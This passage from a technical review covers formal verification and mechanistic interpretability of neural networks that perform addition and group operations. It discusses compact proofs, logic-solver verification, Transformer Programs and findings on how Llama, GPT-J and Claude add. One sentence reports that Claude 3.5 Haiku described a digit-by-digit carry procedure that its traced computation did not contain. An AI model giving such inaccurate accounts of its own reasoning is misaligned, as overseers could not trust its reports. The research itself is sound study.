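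Results for other groups were similar or worse. The explanation failed for 48 of 100 networks trained on S₄ and for 78 of 100 trained on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. Missing pairs were a more common cause of these failures than of those in S₅. The researchers gave the A₅ networks 256 hidden units, twice as many as the S₅ networks, hoping the extra units would fill the gaps, but this made no significant difference. They still got informative bounds for some networks trained on each group.

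### What a vacuous bound says about an explanation

Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation, which Dashiell Stander and colleagues published in 2024. In that explanation, each hidden unit treats all the permutations in a coset alike. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 permutations that move an object from place *j* to place *i*. When the correct answer belongs to a unit's coset, the unit's input is close to zero. Otherwise the unit can become active and favour the answers outside the coset.

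This is true of the five-point mechanism, and it held for all 100 networks. But the mechanism doesn't specify how strongly a unit responds when the correct answer is outside its coset, so a verifier has to assume the weakest response it can't rule out. It also leaves out the constants *w*, which were large. The certified accuracy was 0% in every experiment, even on networks trained without those constants. The idealised margins were positive but smaller than the distance to the real network.

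In an even earlier explanation, from 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the units multiply matrices representing the two operands, but they didn't explain how the ReLU functions carry out the multiplication. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single table of a single unit, their description is equivalent to the two older ones combined. New information about how the units fit together made the certificates possible.

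Wu and colleagues argue that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor or vacuous bound is only weak evidence against one, so the coset explanation could still be true despite the 0% bound. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A better verifier based on cosets might still prove a bound above 0%.

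Experiments on the network's behaviour have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by altering networks and observing the effects, for example by exchanging the tables for the two operands. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group contains no smaller group except the trivial one with a single element, so these networks can't be using the coset method. The results nevertheless pointed in the same direction:

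| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two operands' tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |

An experiment can't confirm an explanation if it gives the same result whether or not the explanation is true. An accuracy certificate close to 100% is harder to obtain by accident, because the verifier has checked the explanation against the weights and bounded the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

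### Cyclic groups and modular addition

The numbers modulo *p* form a cyclic group, meaning that repeatedly adding 1 reaches every element. The circles in the clock and pizza accounts represent this group by rotations, which mathematicians usually write with complex numbers.

Wu and colleagues assume real-valued representations in their main explanation and report only preliminary findings for complex ones. A single pattern describes how each unit's weights depend on an operand in the real case, while the complex case has two patterns of equal strength. They speculate that the networks run the same mechanism on complex numbers and keep the real part of the result. They give no certified accuracy for a cyclic group.

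The full mechanism would be impractical for modular addition because it would need too many units. The rotations of a circle that represent addition modulo a prime *p* carry any point through all *p* positions, so the smallest useful set contains *p* vectors. One unit for every pair of vectors would mean *p*² units. For *p* = 59 that is 3,481, one for each possible input, while the networks that Yip and colleagues studied had 512. Wu and colleagues observed that pairs are more often missing when the set is large relative to the group. In S₅ the smallest useful set has five vectors for 120 elements, but in modular addition it has as many vectors as the group has elements.

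Their appendix on modular arithmetic instead refers to the integral that Yip and colleagues found, which needs only a single sum over units, whereas S₅ needs a double sum. But the result still contains the pizza formula's factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so the margin for one question no longer determines the margin for all the others.

That obstacle looks manageable, because a verifier could check one question for each value of *a* − *b*, which for *p* = 59 means 59 questions instead of 3,481. The total work would grow no faster than the work of the distance step already does. The distance step would be harder, because it would have to include the error from replacing the integral with a few hundred unevenly spaced units. The S₅ certificates did not have to account for that error, because their idealised model is a finite sum that a network can match unit by unit.

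## Verification with logic solvers

A compact proof only works if somebody has explained the network first. Wu and colleagues' verifier gave bounds of practically zero for accurate networks that did not fit their explanation. A logic solver doesn't need an explanation, only the network's weights and a property to check, such as "the correct answer always has the highest logit". It then searches for an input that violates the property.

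### Encoding an adder modulo 3

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the search works. It adds modulo 3 and takes the operands *a* and *b* as ordinary numbers from 0 to 2. With *s* = *a* + *b*, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(s − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(s − 3)

y = s − 3h₁ + 3h₂

The logits for the answers 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2*y* − 1 and 4*y* − 4, so the answer closest to *y* gets the highest logit. For 2 + 2, *s* is 4, the hidden units output 2 and 1, and *y* is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The logits are 0, 1 and 0, so the network correctly answers 1. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs larger exact adders, which are ReLU networks that add modulo a power of two and whose depth and width grow at most linearly with the number of binary digits.

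The solver receives the three formulas as constraints. Further constraints restrict *a* and *b* to whole numbers from 0 to 2 and require the correct answer *c* to satisfy *a* + *b* = *c* + 3*q*, where *c* is 0, 1 or 2 and *q* is 0 or 1. The last constraint negates the property by requiring some wrong answer to have a logit at least as high as that of *c*. This can only happen if *y* is at least ½ away from *c*.

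ReLU is not linear, but it is linear on either side of zero. A unit is "off" when its input is negative and "on" when its input is positive. The solver can therefore split the problem into cases that contain only linear formulas:

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible sums | y | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 2 | s | none |
| on | off | 2 ≤ s ≤ 3 | 6 − 2s | none, since s = 2 gives 2 and s = 3 gives 0 |
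| on | on | s ≥ 3 | s − 3 | none |
| off | on | s ≤ 2 and s ≥ 3 | – | impossible case |

No case contains a violation, so the network is right on all nine pairs.

Suppose training had produced ReLU(*s* − 4) for the second unit. For 2 + 2, *y* would be −2, the logits would be 0, −5 and −12, and the network would wrongly answer 0. The solver would return *a* = 2, *b* = 2 as a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it by running the network. It is harder to confirm that no counterexample exists, because that result is reliable only if the constraints are correct and the solver has no bugs.

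### Splitting fewer units

A network with *m* hidden units has up to 2ᵐ cases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a basic solver may end up examining all of them. For the 512 units in Yip and colleagues' networks, that would be about 10¹⁵⁴ cases.

Solvers avoid many splits by calculating bounds first. If both operands in the example could only be 0 or 1, the sum would never exceed 2, neither unit would ever turn on, and the solver would not need to split at all. With operands up to 2, the input of h₁ lies between −2 and 2, so the unit can be on or off. The solver can still try replacing the ReLU with three linear limits:

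h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ s − 2, h₁ ≤ s/2

These describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU over this range. They make the calculation fast but loose. With such a triangle for each unit, *y* could be anywhere from −1 to 3.5 when *s* = 2, although its true value is 2, so the solver still has to split h₁. In the half where h₁ is off, *s* is at most 2, so the input of h₂ is at most −1. h₂ must then be off too, and the solver doesn't need to split it separately.

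*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) builds this kind of inference into a solver. A linear approximation of the whole network lets the solver deduce the state of more units from those it has already fixed. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, instead starts from values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit only if it has to. The researchers used it to verify properties of networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

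*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that Reluplex's repairs alone might never finish, since fixing one unit can break another constraint. It classifies Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem into parts and uses bounds to rule some of them out.

### The worst case

These improvements don't remove the exponential worst case. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) state in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* that verifying a network with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete. A method that solved every such problem quickly would also give fast methods for a large class of scheduling, routing and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

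The reason is that ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "*x* or *y* or *z* is true". The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

gives 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With one hidden unit per condition, a network can count how many conditions in a long list hold, using 1 − *x* for "not *x*". Asking whether the count can reach the length of the list amounts to solving the whole puzzle, and such puzzles are the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Letting the inputs take any value between 0 and 1 doesn't make the question easier. The network can also output *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, and the question can require these outputs to be zero.

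This doesn't mean that every network is hard to verify. A network that adds may be much easier to verify than one designed to encode a puzzle, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it is.

Jiang and colleagues report that verification is undecidable for transformers that accept inputs of any length, meaning no program can give the right verdict in every case. Addition with a fixed number of digits avoids this problem because the number of inputs is finite.

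### Discrete inputs and continuous ranges

In modular addition with tokens, the two operands determine the state of every hidden unit. A network with 512 units that adds modulo 59 therefore reaches at most 3,481 of the 10¹⁵⁴ conceivable combinations of states, and running it on every pair of operands covers all the combinations it can reach. A solver can improve little on this exhaustive test, which may be why there seems to be no published study in which a solver checks a trained modular adder.

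Enumeration can't cover a continuous range of inputs. If each operand in the modulo-3 example may be off by up to ε, there are infinitely many inputs, but the cases are the same as before. The output is most sensitive for sums just above 2, where *y* = 6 − 2*s* falls twice as fast as *s* rises. If both operands of 1 + 1 are too large by ε, *s* is 2 + 2ε and *y* is 2 − 4ε. The answer stays correct as long as ε is below 1/8, because at *a* = *b* = 1.125 the answers 1 and 2 tie. Sums just below 3 give the same limit.

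A solver can also replace a large discrete set with a continuous range. The five-parameter adder that Ganesan describes should use two digits at a time, but every other digit it attends to slightly affects the result. A solver could let those other digits be any real numbers from 0 to 9 and check the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry at each position. Each query would cover every combination of the other digits, so a few thousand queries could replace 10²⁰ tests. The method might reject a correct network, because it also allows impossible digits such as 3.7. It also requires attention weights that depend only on position, as they appear to in that network. In most transformers they also depend on the tokens, which makes the constraints much harder to solve.

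### Networks that turn into readable code

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to check. Dan Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs in 2023. In these networks, an attention head either copies a value from one selected position or adds up values from all positions that match a rule, and each MLP works as a lookup table. Early in training, a head can blend several options. Training gradually narrows the blend to a single choice, and a script then translates the network into Python code.

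Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 such networks on nine tasks. They used existing software to translate each network and its task into constraints for Z3, a general-purpose solver. They accepted a counterexample only if the extracted Python program also failed on that input. A proof that no counterexample exists cannot be checked this way, so it relies on the translation being faithful.

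One task is to count how often each number in a list occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 should give 2, 1, 2, 1. The lists contain one to seven numbers, each from 0 to 5. One program answered its entire sampled test set correctly, but the solver found that it fails on seven copies of 4, where it outputs 6 instead of 7. The extracted code shows that the program counts the seven occurrences correctly but can only output answers that appeared in its training data, which did not include 7.

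Lee and colleagues then ran a second network with the same configuration on all 335,922 possible lists and found 42 errors. The network failed on all six lists with seven identical numbers and on 36 of the 216 lists in which a number occurs exactly six times. It could output a 6, so the missing answer explains only six of the errors. A uniformly random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 errors about 78% of the time.

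The researchers added training examples with large counts and retrained five networks from different random starting points. Exhaustive testing, rather than the solver, showed that all five were correct on all 335,922 lists. The same kind of repair worked less well for sorting. The first attempt raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 lists, and after about 30 retraining runs only one network was right on every list.

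### What the verifier found for addition

The addition task uses operands of one or two digits. The best network from the original training runs got 75.1% of output tokens right but only 2.7% of whole answers. The token figure is inflated partly because it counts filler in positions that the answer doesn't use. After the researchers rebalanced the operand lengths in the training data and requested more examples, 58.5% of whole answers were right. A network with more attention heads and a different training time reached 76.3%. On a variant of the task that marks each digit's position with a letter, accuracy reached 84.2%.

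None of these networks received a certificate for addition. The checks found a wrong answer even among sums of two one-digit numbers. For 19 + 22, the program gives 31, as if it had lost the carry. The variant with letters gives 107 for 9 + 99, an error in the units digit that a lost carry doesn't explain.

There are at most 12,100 possible questions, counting operands written with leading zeros, fewer than for addition modulo 113. Running the program on all of them would quickly give its exact accuracy, whereas the published 76.3% comes from a sample.

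The architecture can represent correct addition, since Lee and colleagues wrote by hand a Transformer Program that correctly adds numbers of a fixed length. Their program uses two more layers than there are digits, so two-digit operands need four, the same number as the best trained network has. Training did not find such a solution, and sharpening the choices caused some of the errors. Partway through training, one network got 90.5% of whole answers right while its choices were still blends, but the program extracted from it at that moment got only 14.2% right. A guarantee for the extracted program therefore doesn't carry over to the blended network, or vice versa.

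The solver was also slow. On a harder counting task, it took 5,923 seconds to check one trained program on all 46,656 lists of six numbers. Running the program on eight lists a second would have been faster. For lists of seven numbers, the solver had not finished after eight hours, and the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 lists instead. They caution that the timings for one program don't establish a general rule.

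Readable code does not guarantee an understandable program either. The two programs that the researchers examined for ranking numbers by frequency each have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. In one example, a component correctly counts four occurrences of the number 4, but this count lowers the score of the correct answer by 8.6 and the score of a wrong answer by only 1.4. Without that contribution, the correct answer would have won by 0.1. The error only becomes visible when the scores are added up.

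### Proofs for inputs of any length

Jiang and colleagues learn a program directly, without a neural network. The program is written in C-RASP, a small language that can count how many earlier positions in a text satisfy a condition. Other researchers have closely linked C-RASP to what transformers can learn to do on inputs longer than those in their training data.

For example, a C-RASP program can recognise correctly nested brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets. It rejects the text if the closing count ever exceeds the opening count or if the two counts differ at the end.

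The researchers translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. Lustre's existing verification tools call logic solvers, and they can prove a property for texts of every length by showing that it still holds after each additional symbol. The argument that 200 cases are enough for adding on paper has the same structure.

A search procedure proposes programs by making small random changes, and the verifier compares each candidate with a specification. If they differ on some text, that text becomes a new example for the search. Within the 300-second limit, this method produced verified programs for 15 of 18 benchmark languages when the specification was a complete program, and for 11 when the specification was partial and the rest came from examples.

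The benchmarks do not include adding two numbers, and C-RASP cannot even express parity, the task of determining whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. Parity amounts to adding a long row of ones modulo 2. The search never exceeded 80% training accuracy on parity or the other languages that C-RASP cannot express. The programs it does find come with strong guarantees, but they are not extracted from a trained transformer, and the guarantees do not apply to any particular one.

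### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized network

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked with a language model the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) on the task of deciding whether a single or a double quotation mark should close an open quotation. The part of a network that performs such a task is called a circuit, and its connections are called edges.

Several standard operations make a transformer hard to encode for a solver. Attention normally uses softmax, which turns scores into weights with exponentials. It also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, while the fastest solvers allow variables to be multiplied only by constants. Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input.

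Somani trained a model that uses sparsemax, which consists of linear pieces, instead of softmax. It also replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Somani then removed all 25 normalisation layers over another 5,000 training steps, which raised the loss only slightly, from 3.197 to 3.206.

The multiplications in attention remained. Somani replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules, then adjusted only the weights that carry information through those heads. The final circuit has three edges, which run from the embedding through the first MLP and one program head to the logits.

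For each of 1,280 prompts, the program's choice of position is fixed, and exact fractions determine which side of zero each LeakyReLU input falls on. The circuit then reduces to a calculation of two logits. The circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts, and all the checks together took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to compare the circuit's answers on a list of prompts. An earlier encoding, which left more of the work to the solver, took about 494 seconds to set up for a single prompt, a rate at which all 1,280 would have taken over a week.

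The checks also cover a continuous range of internal states, again without a search. If each number in the circuit's final internal list shifts by at most ε, the difference between two logits changes by at most ε times *d*, where *d* is the sum of the absolute differences between their two rows in the unembedding. One division per prompt, of the margin by *d*, therefore gives a limit on ε. With a margin of 3 and a *d* of 150, for example, the answer stays the same for any ε below 0.02. The smallest limit over the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

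The guarantee covers only the choice between two quotation marks, not all the tokens the model could output, and only the prompts that Somani used to build and adjust the circuit. A solver found an input outside this set on which the circuit fails. The model also has another way of doing the task. In the version without programs, switching off the two attention heads that Somani later replaced still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. A proof about the three-edge circuit therefore doesn't explain how the original model closes quotations.

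Choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket is almost the same task, but Somani found no small exact circuit for it. One candidate was right on every prompt used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later candidate got 255 of 256. The only bracket circuit that passed its test, with 512 out of 512, kept all 144 attention heads in the model. That test covered only a sample of prompts, so it doesn't prove the circuit is exact. Because the two tasks are so similar, Somani attributes the difference to how widely the trained network spreads each computation.

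### Verifiers that choose the circuit

In Somani's bracket experiments, the errors appeared only after a circuit had been selected. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make proof part of the selection. Their procedure starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It accepts a removal only if a verifier proves that every output stays within a tolerance δ of the original over a continuous range of inputs. To set up the proof, they combine the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input.

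They compared this with the usual method, which checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs. The experiments used small image classifiers and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. For each dataset they extracted 100 circuits.

| Images | Sampled circuits that stay within tolerance | Time per sampled circuit | Time per certified circuit | Average size, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
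| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

All certified circuits stay within the tolerance, as the method guarantees. They have only a few more components than the sampled ones, but take thousands of times as long to find.

Quirke and colleagues tested their explanation of a five-digit adder by replacing all other components with their average outputs. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues selected circuits using such averages, then checked whether the circuits still worked when the omitted components took any values that a range of inputs could produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. A circuit that passes the test with averages can therefore easily fail with other values, which is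 why compact proofs assume the most harmful ones.

Removing components one at a time can also stop too early, leaving a circuit that could still be made smaller. Suppose a network adds three components modulo 2, with values *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so the output is *x*₂. Removing either copy alone changes the output, but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that their procedure avoids this problem if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and they give conditions under which that holds.

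The same technique could help certify an adder. The margin argument shows that the full network must add correctly if the circuit does so with a margin of more than 2δ. The verifier would supply the worst-case error that Gross and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had to derive by hand. Results so far cover only small vision models, where finding one circuit takes between 3 and 50 minutes.

### Softmax attention

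Verifiers for ordinary transformers have to bound softmax attention instead of replacing it. Suppose a head reads three tokens that would contribute 4, 1 and −2 to the margin, and the unnormalised weight of each token lies somewhere between 1 and 2. The contribution of the head is the weighted average. One way to bound it is to limit each token's share of the attention separately. Each share then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the worst combination gives

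0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

That combination is impossible, because the shares add up to only 0.9. In the true worst case, the harmful token has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, so the average is (4 + 1 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The looser bound would fail to certify this positive margin.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that in the worst case every score is at one end of its range. Raising a token's score increases its weight, which pulls the average towards that token's value. The average is therefore lowest when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so with *n* tokens the verifier compares about *n* candidates instead of 2ⁿ. The result is the tightest sound bound that uses only the score ranges. A tighter one would also have to use the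 connections between scores, or between a token's score and its value. The method certified more inputs than earlier methods on image classifiers with attention.

The scores themselves are another source of error, because each is a sum of products of input-dependent numbers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on these products. If *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *x* and also at most *y*. For *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so the limit *y* is nearly exact and the limit *x* is ten times too high. An earlier verifier always used the same one of the two limits. Liu and colleagues use the mixture

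(1 − α)x + αy

which is a valid upper limit for any α from 0 to 1. They adjust α separately for each product, with the same kind of optimisation that trains neural networks.

They tested this on transformers with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The verifier searched for the largest change to one word's internal representation that provably leaves the classification the same. The new bounds were hardly better than the old ones with one layer, but with six layers they certified changes up to 3.6 times as large, because the errors in each layer are smaller and add up to less. On one of the two datasets, the average time for the six-layer model rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

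Verifying an adder would be a different kind of problem, because the correct sum changes whenever a digit changes. The verifier would have to let all the digits vary and compare the output with the correct sum for those digits, which the constraint *a* + *b* = *c* + 3*q* expresses in the modulo-3 example. Neither study of softmax attention attempts this.

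## What has been observed inside language models that add

A compact proof for a pretrained language model would have to start from an explanation of how that model adds. Several groups have looked for such an explanation, mostly in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are openly available. The first two have six to seven billion weights each. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.

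### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models calculate with a heuristic ensemble, rather than by a general method or by recalling memorised answers. The ensemble consists of many partial rules, each right on some questions, whose contributions to the logits add up to an answer.

Their prompts contain only a calculation, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300. Llama 3 represents every number in this range as a single token, so it produces the whole answer in one step. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, and covered all four basic operations.

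The researchers used activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran the model on one question but replaced a single component's output with its output on another question, such as "21 + 17 =". A component affects the answer if this replacement lowers the probability of the first answer, 158, or raises that of the second, 38. They averaged the effect over 100 questions per operation, all of which the model answers correctly.

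For addition, the model needs only six attention heads. Three of them copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand to the "=" position. Before they do, the first MLP layer adds information about each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The MLPs in the second half of the network calculate the answer from this information.

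Few neurons in those later layers have much effect. Keeping the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replacing the rest with their average outputs still left the correct answers with high logits.

The researchers measure this with a score called faithfulness, which was 0.97 for the addition circuit before they narrowed it down to single neurons. The score divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescales the result so that the full model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged out gets 0. It differs from accuracy because a wrong answer can still get a high ratio. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95. The ratio is exactly 1 whenever the answer is right, so an average below 1 means that the reduced network failed on some questions that the full model answers correctly, though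 we can't tell how many from the score alone.

### Ranges, remainders and digit patterns

The researchers then plotted the activity of the influential neurons for every pair of operands. Neuron 9,208 in layer 31 is most active when the sum is in or near the 250s, and it raises the logits of 250 to 259 more than those of any other numbers. For 117 + 137, it therefore raises the logit of the correct answer, 254, more than those of 244 or 354, but probably does little to separate 254 from 253.

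Most of the other neurons also follow recognisable rules:

- **Ranges.** The neuron responds when an operand or the result lies between two limits.
- **Remainders.** Neuron 1,463 in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit patterns.** Neuron 2,919 in layer 31 responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, and particularly to those ending in 64.
- **Identical operands.** The neuron responds when both operands are the same number.

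Neurons that respond to a single operand often don't promote likely answers. Neuron 10,226 in layer 16 responds to operands up to 100, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons pass information to later layers.

Suppose, as a toy example with invented strengths, that three rules apply to 117 + 137. One adds 2 to the logit of every number from 250 to 259, a second adds 2 to every number ending in 4, and a third adds 1 to every even number. The correct answer, 254, then has a logit of 5. The next-highest logit is 3, shared by numbers such as 252 and 244, so the margin is 2. No single rule is enough to select 254. Without the rule for the 250s, for example, 254 would tie with 244, 264 and every other number ending in 4.

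A program matched neurons to rules, such as "the sum is between 240 and 270", which 7,936 pairs of operands satisfy. To test a neuron against this rule, the program listed the 7,936 pairs for which the neuron most strongly promoted the correct answer, and accepted the match if at least 60% of them satisfied the rule. A neuron could therefore be matched to this rule even if 3,174 of the listed pairs had sums outside the range.

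By this test, 91% of the influential neurons match at least one rule. The threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. "The first operand is even" covers half of all pairs, so a neuron whose activity is unrelated to parity would still reach about 50%. The 91% is also a share of neurons, so it doesn't measure how many sums the model would still get right if every neuron followed its rule exactly.

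### What happens when a rule is disabled

To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers zeroed all the neurons matched to one rule. Accuracy on questions covered by the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most rules, accuracy on other questions fell less.

Most answers stayed correct, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons do not respond to many of the questions their rule covers. Each question also falls under several rules, so the remaining rules can still give the correct answer the highest score.

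The researchers therefore also disabled neurons from several of the rules that apply to a given question. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in every earlier version of the model they tested, back to the first that did arithmetic well, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method during training.

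This is good evidence that the rules matter, but knowing which rules apply to a question does little to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. The researchers compared 50 questions that Llama 3 8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The ones it gets wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower, so the errors seem to come from weak contributions rather than missing rules.

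### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more regular structure in some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 pairs of operands from 0 to 99, and first examined how the models represent a single number.

They describe the representation with nine values. One is the number *a* itself, which places it on a line. The other eight are

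cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

and place it on four circles. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position because they have the same last digit. On the circle with T = 2, there is one position for even numbers and one for odd numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which every tenth step lies directly above an earlier one.

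To test whether GPT-J uses this helix to add, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first operand, then inserted internal values for the right one. Inserting the model's own values raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34 at the most responsive layer. Inserting values rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary of the same size, nine values, raised it by only 6.13. When the researchers assigned the numbers to the helix in random order, the effect disappeared.

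"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add by the clock method known from small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their averages. The model still answered 80% of the test questions correctly. The researchers then replaced each remaining neuron's input with a formula made of a linear part and waves with the four periods. With these formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as with the true inputs, which would mean answering roughly 60% of the questions correctly.

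The central step, combining the helices, remains unexplained. The researchers suspect that the model uses the identity for cos(x + y), but they could not find that calculation in the network. They also fitted the formulas to the neurons' inputs after observing them, whereas a proof would have to derive those inputs from the weights.

The clock account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. The model represents each operand on a helix, but the helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the cause may be a different type of MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two expressions. They think the model probably uses a modified method, and that the clock could be one of several methods it combines.

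They also tried to explain why a model would use circles when a line seems simpler. A straight line accounts for 99.7% of the variance in GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99. But when they added numbers by position along that line, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 came out right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the missing 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 per number, while choosing the right whole number requires an error below 0.5. The circles separate neighbouring numbers much more clearly.

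### Approximate size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is about 92". The other works out the last digit, with features for operands ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results identify the answer as 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

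The features that combine a 6 and a 9 work like entries in an addition table. Units that apply ReLU to the sum of one term for each operand need such an intermediate step, because none of them can detect "the sum is 5" without also responding to a 4 or a 6. A unit's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same terms as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs have the same total. If the unit is active for both sums of 5, that total is positive, and the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The two-part neurons in Llama's MLPs aren't subject to this limit.

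The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the effect of selected features. Reversing the feature for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The paths are therefore real, but the result of an intervention can't always be predicted from them.

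These features belong to a replacement for the model's MLPs that the researchers trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using 30 million features. The replacement's reconstruction error was about 22%, so the traced paths miss a substantial part of the calculation. Each detailed trace also covers only one question, so to study addition more widely, the researchers examined a smaller model on all two-digit sums. They found 2,931 features that were regularly active.

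When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no such procedure in their trace of its computation.

The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959.

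### One addition mechanism for several tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B also reuses its addition mechanism to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. Although the model represents the months on a circle and could in principle add modulo 12, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model uses waves for this sum with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in all the tasks they studied. These neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, fall into separate groups, one for each period.

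*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of this work by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved, explains how the groups divide the problem. For 6 + 8, one group computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that its last digit is 4. Further circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

This is the most orderly mechanism reported in a pretrained model. Its 28 neurons aren't directly comparable with the 3,200 in the heuristic account, because the 28 are those in one layer that several tasks share, while the 3,200 come from 16 layers and include those that turn the sum into logits.

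The researchers tested their explanation by moving the model's internal values around the circles, and the model's answer changed to the expected month. This worked only when they enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, so Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they determine it at their natural size.

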